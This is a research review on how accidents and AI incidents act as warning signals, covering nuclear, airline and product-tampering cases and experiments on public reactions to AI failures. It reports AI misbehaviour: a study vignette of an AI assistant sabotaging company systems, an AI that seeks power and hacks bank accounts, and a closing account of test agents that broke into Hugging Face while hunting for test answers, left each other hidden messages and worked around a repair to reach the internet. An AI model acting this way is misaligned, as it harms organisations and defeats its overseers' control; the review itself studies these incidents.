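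Nearly three years later, on 25 January 1982, a tube burst in a steam generator at the Ginna plant in New York State. Like the stuck valve, the broken tube let water escape from the system that cools the core. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (1982), the reactor shut down at 9:28 a.m. and the staff notified the NRC five minutes later. The estimated releases beyond the site were below 25% of the legal limit. The largest dose recorded for a worker that day was 240 millirems, and the rules allowed 1,250 in three months.

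Ginna had no aftermath comparable to that of Three Mile Island. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked the NRC to impose conditions before the plant restarted, and the agency granted part of the request (Malsch, 1982, *Review of Director's Decision DD-82-11*). According to an NRC analysis, the most probable cause of the accident was a piece of metal that workers had left inside during a 1975 repair.

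The theory of signals may explain the difference. The NRC already required plants to plan for a burst tube, and tubes had burst at three other plants. Under Bayes' rule, a fourth case would raise the estimated rate by about a third if those three were the only evidence, and by less if there was other evidence. The staff also handled the leak competently, and investigators found a cause that had little to do with other reactors.

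However, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Ginna differed in more than signal value. At Three Mile Island the company lost the reactor, and the clean-up lasted until 1993. Even someone who didn't care about radiation could have learned that a utility can lose its investment in a few hours. The two cases also aren't independent, because the improvements made after Three Mile Island included dedicated telephone lines to the NRC. Ginna may have been a smaller event partly because the industry had learned from Three Mile Island.

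### Reactor orders before 1979

People often say that Three Mile Island ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives the number of reactors that utilities ordered and cancelled each year:

| Year | Orders | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
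| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

Reactor orders had fallen by 95% between 1973 and 1978. In the four years before the accident, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. Of the 124 cancellations up to 2003, 53 came before 1979.

*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) gives several other reasons for the decline. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only around 3% after the oil shocks. Utilities usually wanted 15–20% more capacity than they needed at peak demand, and by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the accident, which made expensive plants harder to finance. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent power producers. France, Germany and Britain had rising costs and delays too,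 without an accident like Three Mile Island.

Koomey and Hultman accept that the Three Mile Island accident delayed some plants under construction and made them more expensive, but they think other causes together had more effect on new orders. In *Three Mile Island*, Hultman and Koomey (2013) warn against overstating Fukushima's effect in the same way, because nuclear power already had economic problems around the world before 2011.

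Koomey and Hultman's argument counts against Three Mile Island as the main cause of the decline, but not against signals in general. They also mention a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and three General Electric engineers who joined antinuclear organisations. Both events could have damaged confidence in the people running the industry. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reports that safety and environmental concerns helped lengthen the average construction time from about seven years in 1970 to twelve around 1980. Public worry about nuclear power may therefore have contributed to the decline well before the accident.

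The American reactor fleet kept growing after the accident, from 69 operable reactors at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had already ordered. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead, in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, that the accident halted the fleet's growth. Their argument is more plausible for new orders. Utilities placed none between 1979 and 2003, and the accident may have prevented a recovery. The order figures can't settle this, because high interest rates and spare capacity would also have discouraged a recovery.

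An industry estimate put the added fuel costs after Three Mile Island at up to $500 billion. The industry had an interest in a high figure, since it made caution about nuclear power look expensive. Any such estimate also depends on how many reactors the analyst assumes would have been running without the accident. An analyst who assumes that the boom of 1973 would have continued blames the accident for losses that were already likely in 1978.

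Utilities cancelled 18 reactors in 1982, the year a tube burst at Ginna. That was more than in any other year and three times as many as in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The timing was a coincidence, so comparing cancellations alone could wrongly suggest that the burst tube frightened the industry more than the meltdown did. Ginna also couldn't have reduced new orders, because utilities had stopped ordering reactors after 1978.

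### The DC-10 crash in Chicago

On 25 May 1979, two months after Three Mile Island, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Report on the 1979 Chicago Crash* (1979), improper maintenance had damaged the pylon, the structure that holds the engine to the wing. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, recommended removing the engine before the pylon. American Airlines thought it was more efficient to remove both together with a forklift, but a small mistake by the operator could crack the pylon. Inspectors found cracks in four more of the airline's DC-10s and in two belonging to Continental Airlines.

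The investigators also criticised the aircraft's design. When the engine tore away, it cut hydraulic lines, so panels that give the left wing extra lift retracted. The same damage disabled the warning system, so the pilots had no warning that the wing was about to stall. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had failed to detect the bad maintenance. The crash therefore gave people reasons to doubt the aircraft, the airlines and the regulator. The Air Current's *Searching for 40 year old lessons for Boeing* quotes the writer John Newhouse, who recalled that many people wondered whether the crash was a rare exception or an accident waiting to happen.

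The FAA grounded the DC-10 for 37 days. Barnett and Lofaso (1983), in *After the Crash*, used market-share data to estimate how many passengers had moved to other kinds of aircraft. Less than a year after the crash, they could detect no resistance to flying the DC-10. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of airline safety research, adds that they compared 18 routes in the six months before and after the crash and found no systematic change.

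Passengers may still have been afraid at first. They couldn't fly on an American DC-10 for several weeks soon after the crash, so some of the early fear could have faded before the aircraft returned. Barnett and Lofaso also had no data on average fares, and airlines might have kept their passengers by lowering prices. According to The Air Current, the manufacturer reported in the summer of 1980 that 5% of the public said they would not fly on a DC-10. That might be too few people to show up in market shares, or people may have been less careful when booking than when answering a survey.

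The crash seems to have affected the manufacturer more. McDonnell Douglas lost about 10% of its market value in the first four days and another 10% when the FAA announced the grounding. Alitalia cancelled an order for six DC-10s and chose Boeing 747s instead. DC-10 deliveries fell from 41 in 1980 to 25 in 1981 and 11 in 1982, and McDonnell Douglas's president told shareholders that the company had lost at least some sales because of the crash and its aftermath.

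An airline may refuse to buy an aircraft because it expects passengers to avoid it, doubts the design, or can't afford to have its fleet grounded again. Rose points out that the grounding cost airlines money and made expensive modifications more likely, so the fall in share prices doesn't prove that the aircraft's reputation had suffered. Two more DC-10s had fatal accidents later in 1979, both due to human error, and there was a recession in the early 1980s.

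Even the size of the market's response is uncertain. McDonnell Douglas shares recovered some of their losses when investigators began to suspect maintenance as the cause. Rose reports one set of estimates in which the shares were still down 14–22% on various dates in July 1979. Another researcher tried to reproduce these results and got estimates ranging from a 1% gain to a 21% loss, none of them statistically significant.

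### A deadly crash with little lasting effect

On 19 July 1989 another DC-10 crashed, at Sioux City, Iowa, killing more than 100 people. Early reports said the design of the hydraulic system was a major factor. This time the FAA didn't ground the fleet, so researchers could see how passengers behaved immediately afterwards.

*The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) used reservations from travel agencies in five states. In the first few weeks after the crash, more than a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 chose another aircraft. Within two months, DC-10 bookings had recovered to within 10% of the expected level. The researchers found no sign that airlines had cut fares on DC-10 flights to win passengers back.

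Investors reacted even less. Rose notes that McDonnell Douglas shares fell by 0.9% the next day, when the whole market fell by 0.7%, and then gained over the following week. Sioux City is a useful comparison because the aircraft was the same type as in Chicago and its design was again in doubt. Perhaps another ten years of flights had given people more evidence about the DC-10, so one crash changed their estimates of its safety less. An equally good explanation for investors' calm is that the aircraft was not grounded.

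"Little lasting effect" refers to bookings and the share price. The travel agency data cover only eight weeks, and a shortfall of up to 10% could still matter to an airline. The crash may also have changed how engineers designed aircraft, which these data wouldn't show.

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and another in Ethiopia. *A statistical analysis of the potential impact of Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (2020), a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found no statistically significant avoidance of the aircraft afterward. But it looked at only two routes, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

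### The Tylenol poisonings

In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, that somebody had filled with cyanide. The poisoner had apparently tampered with bottles after they left the factory. The police never solved the murders. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled the capsules nationwide.

People learned from the poisonings that someone was willing to kill strangers at random, and that anyone could open a bottle in a shop and put it back without leaving an obvious trace. Other companies' medicines had the same packaging fault, which would have remained even if the police had caught the poisoner the next day.

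The main practical response was to change the packaging. Manufacturers introduced tamper-resistant packs, and the US government soon required them for many nonprescription medicines. These packs offered some protection against any poisoner, including an imitator, so they could reduce the danger while the culprit was still free. They did less to address the signal that somebody wanted to do this kind of harm.

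By one estimate, after Tylenol killed people, Johnson & Johnson's shareholders lost $2.11 billion and shareholders in other drug companies lost about $4.06 billion, almost twice as much. If the public had concluded only that Tylenol was dangerous, competitors should have gained customers.

The losses elsewhere in the industry suggest that investors saw the poisonings as news about all packaged medicines. They don't show that investors or customers expected more poisonings, since share prices could fall just because every company would have to pay for new packaging if the government required it. The dispute over McDonnell Douglas shares is also a reason to be cautious about the exact figures. The effect on a whole industry is even harder to estimate, because a small error in the percentage becomes a large error in dollars.

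### Choosing cases by their outcome

Three Mile Island, the Chicago crash and the Tylenol poisonings are famous largely because so much happened afterwards. A list of famous cases would therefore suggest that ominous events usually have large consequences, even if most are soon forgotten. One case is enough to show that an accident without deaths can be important, but not how often such accidents have large effects.

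A list of famous cases leaves out events such as the bad management at the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts. The NRC's 1982 quarterly report to Congress listed it with Ginna among four "abnormal occurrences" at nuclear plants. In October 1979, Pilgrim's owner told the NRC that its system for controlling explosive gases after an accident met the rules, which was false. The company discovered the mistake in early 1980 but didn't tell the NRC, and the plant operated without full compliance until June 1981. In a separate incident, operators partly disabled the controls that automatically close some safety valves, and the plant ran like this for 89 hours until an NRC inspector noticed. The NRC concluded that the false statement wasn't deliberate but proposed a fine of $550,000, which the company paid.

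Pilgrim had many of the features that should make an event a strong signal. It involved nuclear power, the managers looked incompetent, and the regulator had received false information only months after Three Mile Island. Yet it isn't a standard example in writing about signal value. Perhaps few people heard about it, or perhaps they lost interest because there was no emergency. If researchers base a theory only on events that caused an outcry, they never test it against cases like Pilgrim.

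Airline research is more reliable because it uses larger samples. Rose describes a study by Borenstein and Zimmerman of 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board between 1962 and 1985. The airline's shares fell by an average of only 1.3% on the first trading day after an accident. Before the United States deregulated air fares, accidents had almost no effect on demand for the airline's flights. In 13 later accidents, the airline lost about 10–15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, though this result was barely statistically significant.

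Another study in Rose's review, by Mitchell and Maloney, comes closer to testing whether investors treat a crash as news about how well an airline is run. If they do, they should react more strongly to pilot error than to crashes in which the airline wasn't at fault. The study compared 34 crashes of the first kind with 22 of the second. Shares fell by about 1.6% on the first day after a pilot-error crash and by roughly half as much after the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but the estimates were so imprecise that the true effects could have been equal. Higher insurance premiums also accounted for a third to a half of the loss after pilot error.

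A single famous case can also distort an average. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that manufacturers lose $21.3 million on average when a fatal crash raises doubts about the structure of their aircraft. Rose warns that the Chicago crash may account for much of this figure. The same data showed no significant effect for aircraft made by Boeing or Lockheed. Rose also notes that these samples include only fatal accidents, which are the worst and most publicised. They omit near misses, some of which might reveal more about an airline than a crash does.

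Researchers also usually infer the signal value of famous events afterwards. Burns and colleagues, for example, say the high signal value of nuclear events helps explain the public's reaction to Three Mile Island. The 1984 ratings support this but don't fully resolve the circularity. They appeared five years after the accident, so participants who judged a small reactor accident ominous may have been thinking of what had followed Three Mile Island.

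Studying the same places over time comes closer to measuring a signal than working backwards from the size of an outcry. Rogers (1997) did this in two communities, examining how risk perception changed after local events. Two communities are too few to show which kinds of event matter most. To find that out, researchers would need to rate many new incidents as soon as they happened, including obscure ones like Pilgrim, and then wait to see which had an aftermath.

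## Experiments on how people generalise from one AI failure

After the Tylenol poisonings, other drug companies lost value too, perhaps because their medicines came in the same kind of packaging. The damage from an AI incident can similarly spread only if people think other AI systems resemble the one that went wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that any program for calculating benefits has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and one turns out to have it. If people think there is a 60% chance that a second program runs the same software, their estimate of the chance that it is faulty should rise to 64% (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 10%). If they think there is only a 10% chance that it runs the same software, their estimate should rise to 19%.

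### Mistakes in public benefits

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people on failures of AI in government. The title refers to people generalising from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from one person's failure to other people.

One experiment used a real news story about a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas. An algorithm recalculated how much care she needed and cut it from 56 hours a week to 32, without explanation. Other participants read the same story with "a person" in place of "an algorithm". Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. Two more experiments used similar stories about other benefits:

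| Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 202 people trained or working in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |

The effect is consistent but modest. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about an algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. People with a technical background generalised as much as everyone else.

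None of the participants read about an algorithm that had worked properly, so the experiments can't show how much the failure changed anyone's mind. People may already have expected more mistakes from algorithms. In a later experiment with 502 people, Longoni and colleagues tried to address this by telling everyone that 35–40% of benefit calculations were wrong on average. The difference was, if anything, larger (5.44 against 4.77). But the figure covered all calculations, so participants could still have assumed that algorithms made most of the mistakes.

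The human comparison is also a little artificial, because a state could use one algorithm to calculate all its residents' benefits but would be unlikely to give that job to one person.

The effect almost disappeared when participants read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common. Without this note, the ratings were 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. With it, they were 4.64 and 4.45. If people simply disliked algorithms, the note shouldn't have mattered. However, participants also read that the algorithms would be hard to group together, which comes close to telling them not to generalise.

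Human oversight removed the effect too. After an algorithm failed in Michigan, people rated an algorithm working alone in Ohio at 5.39, but one that assisted a human decision-maker at only 4.30. Perhaps the assisting algorithm seemed less like the one that had failed, or perhaps people expected the human to catch mistakes.

In three of the experiments, people who read about an algorithm's failure were also less willing to apply for help from an agency that used an algorithm. The researchers estimate that the expectation of another failure accounted for only about a quarter to a third of this small ripple effect. The rest may reflect a dislike of letting algorithms decide such things, whether or not they make mistakes.

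How a story names the culprit may also matter. When participants read about the same kind of error, they rated the chance of another failure at 5.14 if an algorithm had made it, 4.46 if a person had and 4.21 if a brand had. A headline that blames "AI" might therefore do more damage to other AI companies than one that blames the company responsible.

### The AI double standard

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied something closer to misalignment than a wrong calculation. In their story, an office assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts the whole department's work. In a neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and nothing bad happens. The assistant was an AI for some participants and a human for others.

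Participants rated how likely the assistant was to behave badly in various ways, such as breaking the law against instructions. They also rated the group it belonged to. These questions are fairly close to signal value because they concern what others in the group might do. The neutral version provides the baseline that the benefits experiments lacked.

In the first study, with 720 people, the group was either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. The second study, with 684 people, asked about AIs or humans in general and gave the assistant a name, Ezal. The table shows how much higher the ratings of bad behaviour were after the sabotage than after the neutral story, on a scale from 1 to 7:

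| Assistant | Increase for the assistant | Increase for its group |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed chatbot | 1.90 | 1.19 (chatbot assistants) |
| Unnamed human | 2.63 | 0.82 (human assistants) |
| AI called Ezal | 2.79 | 1.10 (all AIs) |
| Human called Ezal | 2.88 | 0.10 (all humans) |

In the first study, the sabotage damaged the reputations of AIs in general and humans in general, and the difference in damage wasn't statistically significant. In the second, it damaged the reputation of AIs but hardly affected that of humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard.

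Participants still thought worse of humans than of AIs, though the phrase could suggest the opposite. Even after reading about the sabotage, they rated AIs in general at 3.61 for bad behaviour, while those who read the neutral story about a human rated humans in general at 4.05. The AI's behaviour changed opinions more, but from a much lower starting point.

Bayes' rule could explain this without any unfairness to AIs. Most adults have met thousands of people and heard of many crimes, so one more dishonest human assistant adds almost nothing to what they know about humanity. They have much less evidence about whether AIs sabotage their employers, so a single case could reasonably change their view more.

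It's also hard to say why the two studies gave different results for humans. The second study introduced a name, widened the groups and asked every participant about both AIs and humans. Any of these changes could have made the human assistant seem less typical of the group. "All humans" is a very broad category, and a fairer comparison might have been between AI and human office workers.

Some participants may have found the story confusing, since chatbots don't usually need excuses for missing deadlines. The researchers excluded about 18% of the people they recruited, more than they had expected, largely for failing a check on whether the assistant was an AI or a human.

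### Are all AI systems alike?

Both research teams suggest that people see AI systems as one homogeneous group. Psychologists have long found that people think members of other groups resemble each other more than members of their own group do, and few people see algorithms as part of their own group. When Longoni and colleagues asked 300 people to rate how much they belonged to the same group as various agents, the average rating was 5.34 out of 7 for humans and 1.86 for algorithms.

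The benefits experiments provide some direct evidence for this explanation. In the experiment with 502 people, participants rated the algorithms that do such work as more alike than the people who do it (5.60 against 4.46). Statistically, this belief accounted for about 72% of the difference in expected failures. But the researchers asked about similarity only after participants had predicted another failure, so some participants may have said that algorithms are alike to justify their prediction. Manoli and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

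In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) replicated the effect but explained it differently. They ran four experiments in different settings and again found that people generalised more from AI errors than from human ones. They attribute this to people's belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. If they are right, telling people that AI systems differ might help less than showing them that a company has corrected the fault.

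People may also generalise to algorithms that do quite different work. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) examined how seeing one algorithm perform badly affects people's aversion to unrelated ones. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that, in that study, this made people less willing to use the other algorithms.

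If people treat AI systems as interchangeable because they know little about them, they should generalise less from one system's failure as they get to know individual products. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants, who clearly distinguished between brands. Among those who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT for trust, and 60% put ChatGPT above Gemini. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it.

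These results don't show that a failure by one assistant would reduce trust in that assistant alone. Respondents were asked to rank the assistants, which encouraged them to find differences, and people presumably choose products they already trust. Someone can also prefer one assistant to another and still believe that both could fail in the same way. A similar share of each leading assistant's users, 35–37%, said they trusted AI in general.

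In the benefits research, people who scored well on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms generalised as much as those who scored badly. The quiz didn't cover familiarity with everyday products, so this result also leaves open whether such familiarity makes a difference. Researchers could test this directly by telling regular users of one assistant about a serious failure in another and asking what they now expect from their own.

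Generalising may often be reasonable, because different companies sometimes build products on the same model, as when Microsoft based its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. A fault in the model could then affect both companies' products, and a user who worried only about the brand in the news would underestimate the risk.

### When people learn little from failure

Other recent experiments find that people respond weakly to an AI's mistakes. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Its accuracy differed between tasks. Participants changed their beliefs in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but only about half as much as it requires. When their estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 or 4 points higher, so most of what they had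 learned did not carry over to different work.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss difficult reasoning questions with a chatbot. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right, but only 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. When they weren't told the answers, the chatbot that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time.

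This result is compatible with the research on government benefits, in which participants read that the algorithm had failed. The result suggests that many AI errors have no signal value because nobody notices them. News coverage may matter partly because people learn from it that a plausible answer was wrong.

Even a failure that people notice may not worry them for long. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, people at first relied much less on inaccurate algorithms than on equally inaccurate humans, but this difference tended to fade over the following days. The finding concerns the algorithm that made the mistakes, so it doesn't show how long people distrust other algorithms.

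People who have experienced AI failures themselves may be calmer about them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected 365 ratings of ways AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users, can fail. People rated failures they had experienced as less severe than ones they hadn't, and said they were more willing to delegate again. Experience may have reassured them, but people who found such failures alarming may also have stopped using agents and so had fewer chances to experience them.

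The kind of mistake probably matters as well. Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people infer too much from an AI's failure at tasks humans find easy. A person who can't count the letters in a word probably can't do advanced mathematics, but the same inference doesn't hold for AI. A trivial mistake may therefore lower people's opinion of a system more than it should.

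### Intent and blame

If an AI system seems to have caused harm on purpose, people might respond as they do to an attack. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested part of this idea with stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. About 160 participants each read one of three versions and rated the blame due to the AI and its user from 0 to 100:

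| What led to the hacking | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decided to seek power and chose hacking to pay for it | 73 | 49 |

The first version describes misuse and the other two describe misalignment. People blamed the AI much more when it had chosen to hack, but they didn't blame it any more when it had also chosen the goal. This is surprising if they were thinking about the future, because an AI that wants power may act again without being asked, while one that was careless about how to make money might be safe if nobody asks it for money. Blame alone can't show whether participants saw this difference.

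Carro and Lagnado didn't ask participants to rate the AI's intent, but in an earlier study of the version in which the AI chose hacking, 26% of participants' explanations referred to intent or foresight and 20% to autonomy. Many people apparently thought the AI knew what it was doing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also cites an experiment in which people attributed fairly similar mental states to a human, a group and a robot.

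But people don't treat an AI exactly like a human wrongdoer. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking, participants consistently saw a human as more of a cause than an AI in the same role. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. People might therefore be less angry at an AI that fails than at a human who does, but more worried that others like it will fail too.

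When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, participants considered the developer an important cause and held the user, but not the AI, less responsible. A company that points out that its AI acted unexpectedly may therefore draw attention to the system without reducing attention to itself.

Fewer people blame the AI when it does harm by accident and they have to divide up legal fault. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a voice-cloning scam and a loss of data. Only 36% assigned any fault to the AI. When the researchers explained that an AI can't legally be at fault, jurors moved some of this blame to the victim or the user instead of the company that had deployed the system. This happened in 27% to 73% of cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

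How jurors divide the blame might affect what an incident signals. Jurors who blame a careless user may expect careful users to be safe, while those who blame the company have more reason to worry about its other products. The study didn't measure what jurors expected to happen next, so it can't test this.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to hold the harm constant while varying only whether an AI incident is a failure, misuse or misalignment. The bank-hacking study comes closest, but it has no version in which the AI malfunctions and no question about future risk.

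Stories about different types of AI incident often differ in how much harm they describe. The questionnaire for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes an error in which an AI gives a student a wrong answer in maths homework, and a case of misuse in which a misinformation campaign causes widespread social harm. If people found the campaign more alarming, it might be because of the intent or the damage.

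A better experiment could describe a bank's AI assistant that puts $500 from each of 2,000 customers into a risky investment and loses all of it. Only the explanation would change:

| Version | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Failure | The assistant misread the customers' instructions |
| Misuse | A criminal who controlled the investment used the assistant to move the money |
| Misalignment | The bank asked for higher profits, and the assistant moved the money although it knew this was forbidden |
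| No incident | The assistant worked normally and nobody lost money |

Participants would then estimate the chance of a loss at least as bad in the next year at the same bank, at a bank that uses another company's AI, and at a bank that uses no AI. The signal value of each incident would be the difference between these estimates and those of people who read about no incident. Questions about blame and intent should come afterwards, so they don't influence the estimates.

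People's estimates for the three banks would show how they generalised from the incident. After a failure, they might worry mainly about banks with the same software. After misuse, they might expect criminals to try other banks too, including those without AI. If people see AIs as one group with similar motives, misalignment should raise their estimates for the other company's AI more than a failure does. If it doesn't, the appearance of intent probably adds little to the signal.

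The experiment would also need to separate intent from ability. An assistant that understands a rule and breaks it seems more capable than one that misreads instructions, and people might fear it for that reason alone. Researchers could ask participants how capable they think the assistant is, or add a version in which a highly capable assistant makes an honest mistake. They should also write several stories of each type, in case people are reacting to the bank setting.

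Another change would test whether people think the danger is over. Half of the participants could learn that engineers had fixed the fault, police had caught the criminal or the developer had retrained the assistant, depending on the incident. If a misalignment incident feels like an attack by someone still at large, retraining may reassure people less than a repair does after an ordinary failure.

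Researchers would need roughly 130 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, about the size found in the first benefits experiments. Differences between types of AI incident may well be smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 390 people per version, or nearly 1,600 for the four versions in the table.

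## AI incidents as signals of failure, misuse or misalignment

Until someone runs such an experiment, researchers can only infer from work on other hazards what the three types of AI incident signal. An AI failure resembles a reactor accident, because it may suggest that the makers were careless or that the technology isn't ready. Misuse resembles an attack, because it shows that people want to do harm with AI and that the safeguards didn't stop them.

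A misalignment incident could carry both signals. Nobody in charge wanted the harm, which suggests that nobody is in control. The system was also pursuing a goal, and may try another route if its makers block the first.

| Type of incident | What people may conclude | What might reassure them |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The makers are careless or the technology isn't ready | A repair to every copy of the system |
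| Misuse | Hostile people have a new tool and the safeguards are weak | Arrests and stronger safeguards |
| Misalignment | Nobody is in control and the system may try again | Evidence that the system now behaves differently |

If this inference is right, misalignment should alarm people more than a failure that does the same harm. But it may be wrong, since people in the bank-hacking study blamed an AI no more for choosing its own goal than for choosing criminal means to a goal its user had set. Comparing real incidents can't settle the question either, because they differ in many ways besides their type. Real incidents also show that it can be hard to decide which type an incident belongs to.

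### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

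The dragging was probably more informative than the collision. A careful human might also have hit someone who landed in front of the car, but would probably not have driven on with her underneath. The fault also affected other cars, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

The company's conduct was also worrying. Cruise staff met officials the next day and played them a video of the crash, but a bad internet connection interrupted it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about it, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. The firm found no plan to deceive the regulators, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

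California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said it hadn't seen the dragging at first, and it might have acted sooner if it had, so the delay doesn't show that the concealment mattered more than the crash.

Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company later admitted in a criminal case that it had given federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it also cited the cost of expansion and growing competition.

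Regulators don't seem to have treated the crash as evidence about all driverless cars. In March 2024 California allowed Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, to expand its service. Most people lacked the separate records that officials had on the two companies, so they may have generalised more from the crash.

### Criminals with AI agents

In September 2026 Google described an attack by someone who seemed to want money. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into an organisation's systems, then used AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The agents dealt with technical problems without a human operator.

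People already knew that criminals steal passwords, and the Italian workers who rated digital hazards considered this kind of theft very risky. The new information was about what criminals can do with AI agents. If agents can do most of the work, one criminal can attack more targets, so people should expect more attacks even if the number of criminals stays the same.

A failed attempt at misuse can also be informative. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to make a working tool that exploits a previously unknown software flaw. They planned a mass attack, but their own mistakes probably interfered with it, and the software's maker fixed the flaw. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), Google also found that state-backed hackers were increasingly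 interested in such methods.

Misuse may seem to signal a more lasting danger when criminals download an unrestricted model than when they trick a commercial chatbot. The chatbot's developer can strengthen its safeguards or close the account, but nobody can take back a downloaded model.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, faced this uncertainty in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company wrote of an "attacker" and reported the intrusion to the police, but didn't know whether the attacker had used a commercial model or an open one. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked their requests because the models couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers.

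Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models, not a criminal, had broken into Hugging Face while the company was testing them. The harm was the same, but an apparent case of misuse had become one of misalignment.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Over the next two months, three more developers and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had acted against real organisations during tests. The tests measured how good the models were at hacking, so the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The models reached the internet in different ways:

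| Who disclosed it | Date in 2026 | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | They found and used an unknown flaw |
| Anthropic | 30 July | A contractor's test environment had an open connection by mistake |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 4 August | The testers had allowed access |
| Meta | 5 August | The same contractor made the same kind of mistake |
| Google | September | The same contractor had apparently set up a test wrongly |

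OpenAI (2026) said that its models had been seeking the answers to a test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold them. OpenAI gave a fuller account in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reporting that agents meant to work separately had found a way to leave each other messages. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related fault in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Trained staff at Three Mile Island had similarly misunderstood the state of their own system.

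The incident also had something in common with an attack, because the agents got round a repair, much as terrorists adapt to precautions. A mechanical fault, such as a valve stuck open, doesn't adapt in this way. In early July OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the service that the agents had exploited, which happened to delete the agents' messages. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate and to reach the internet.

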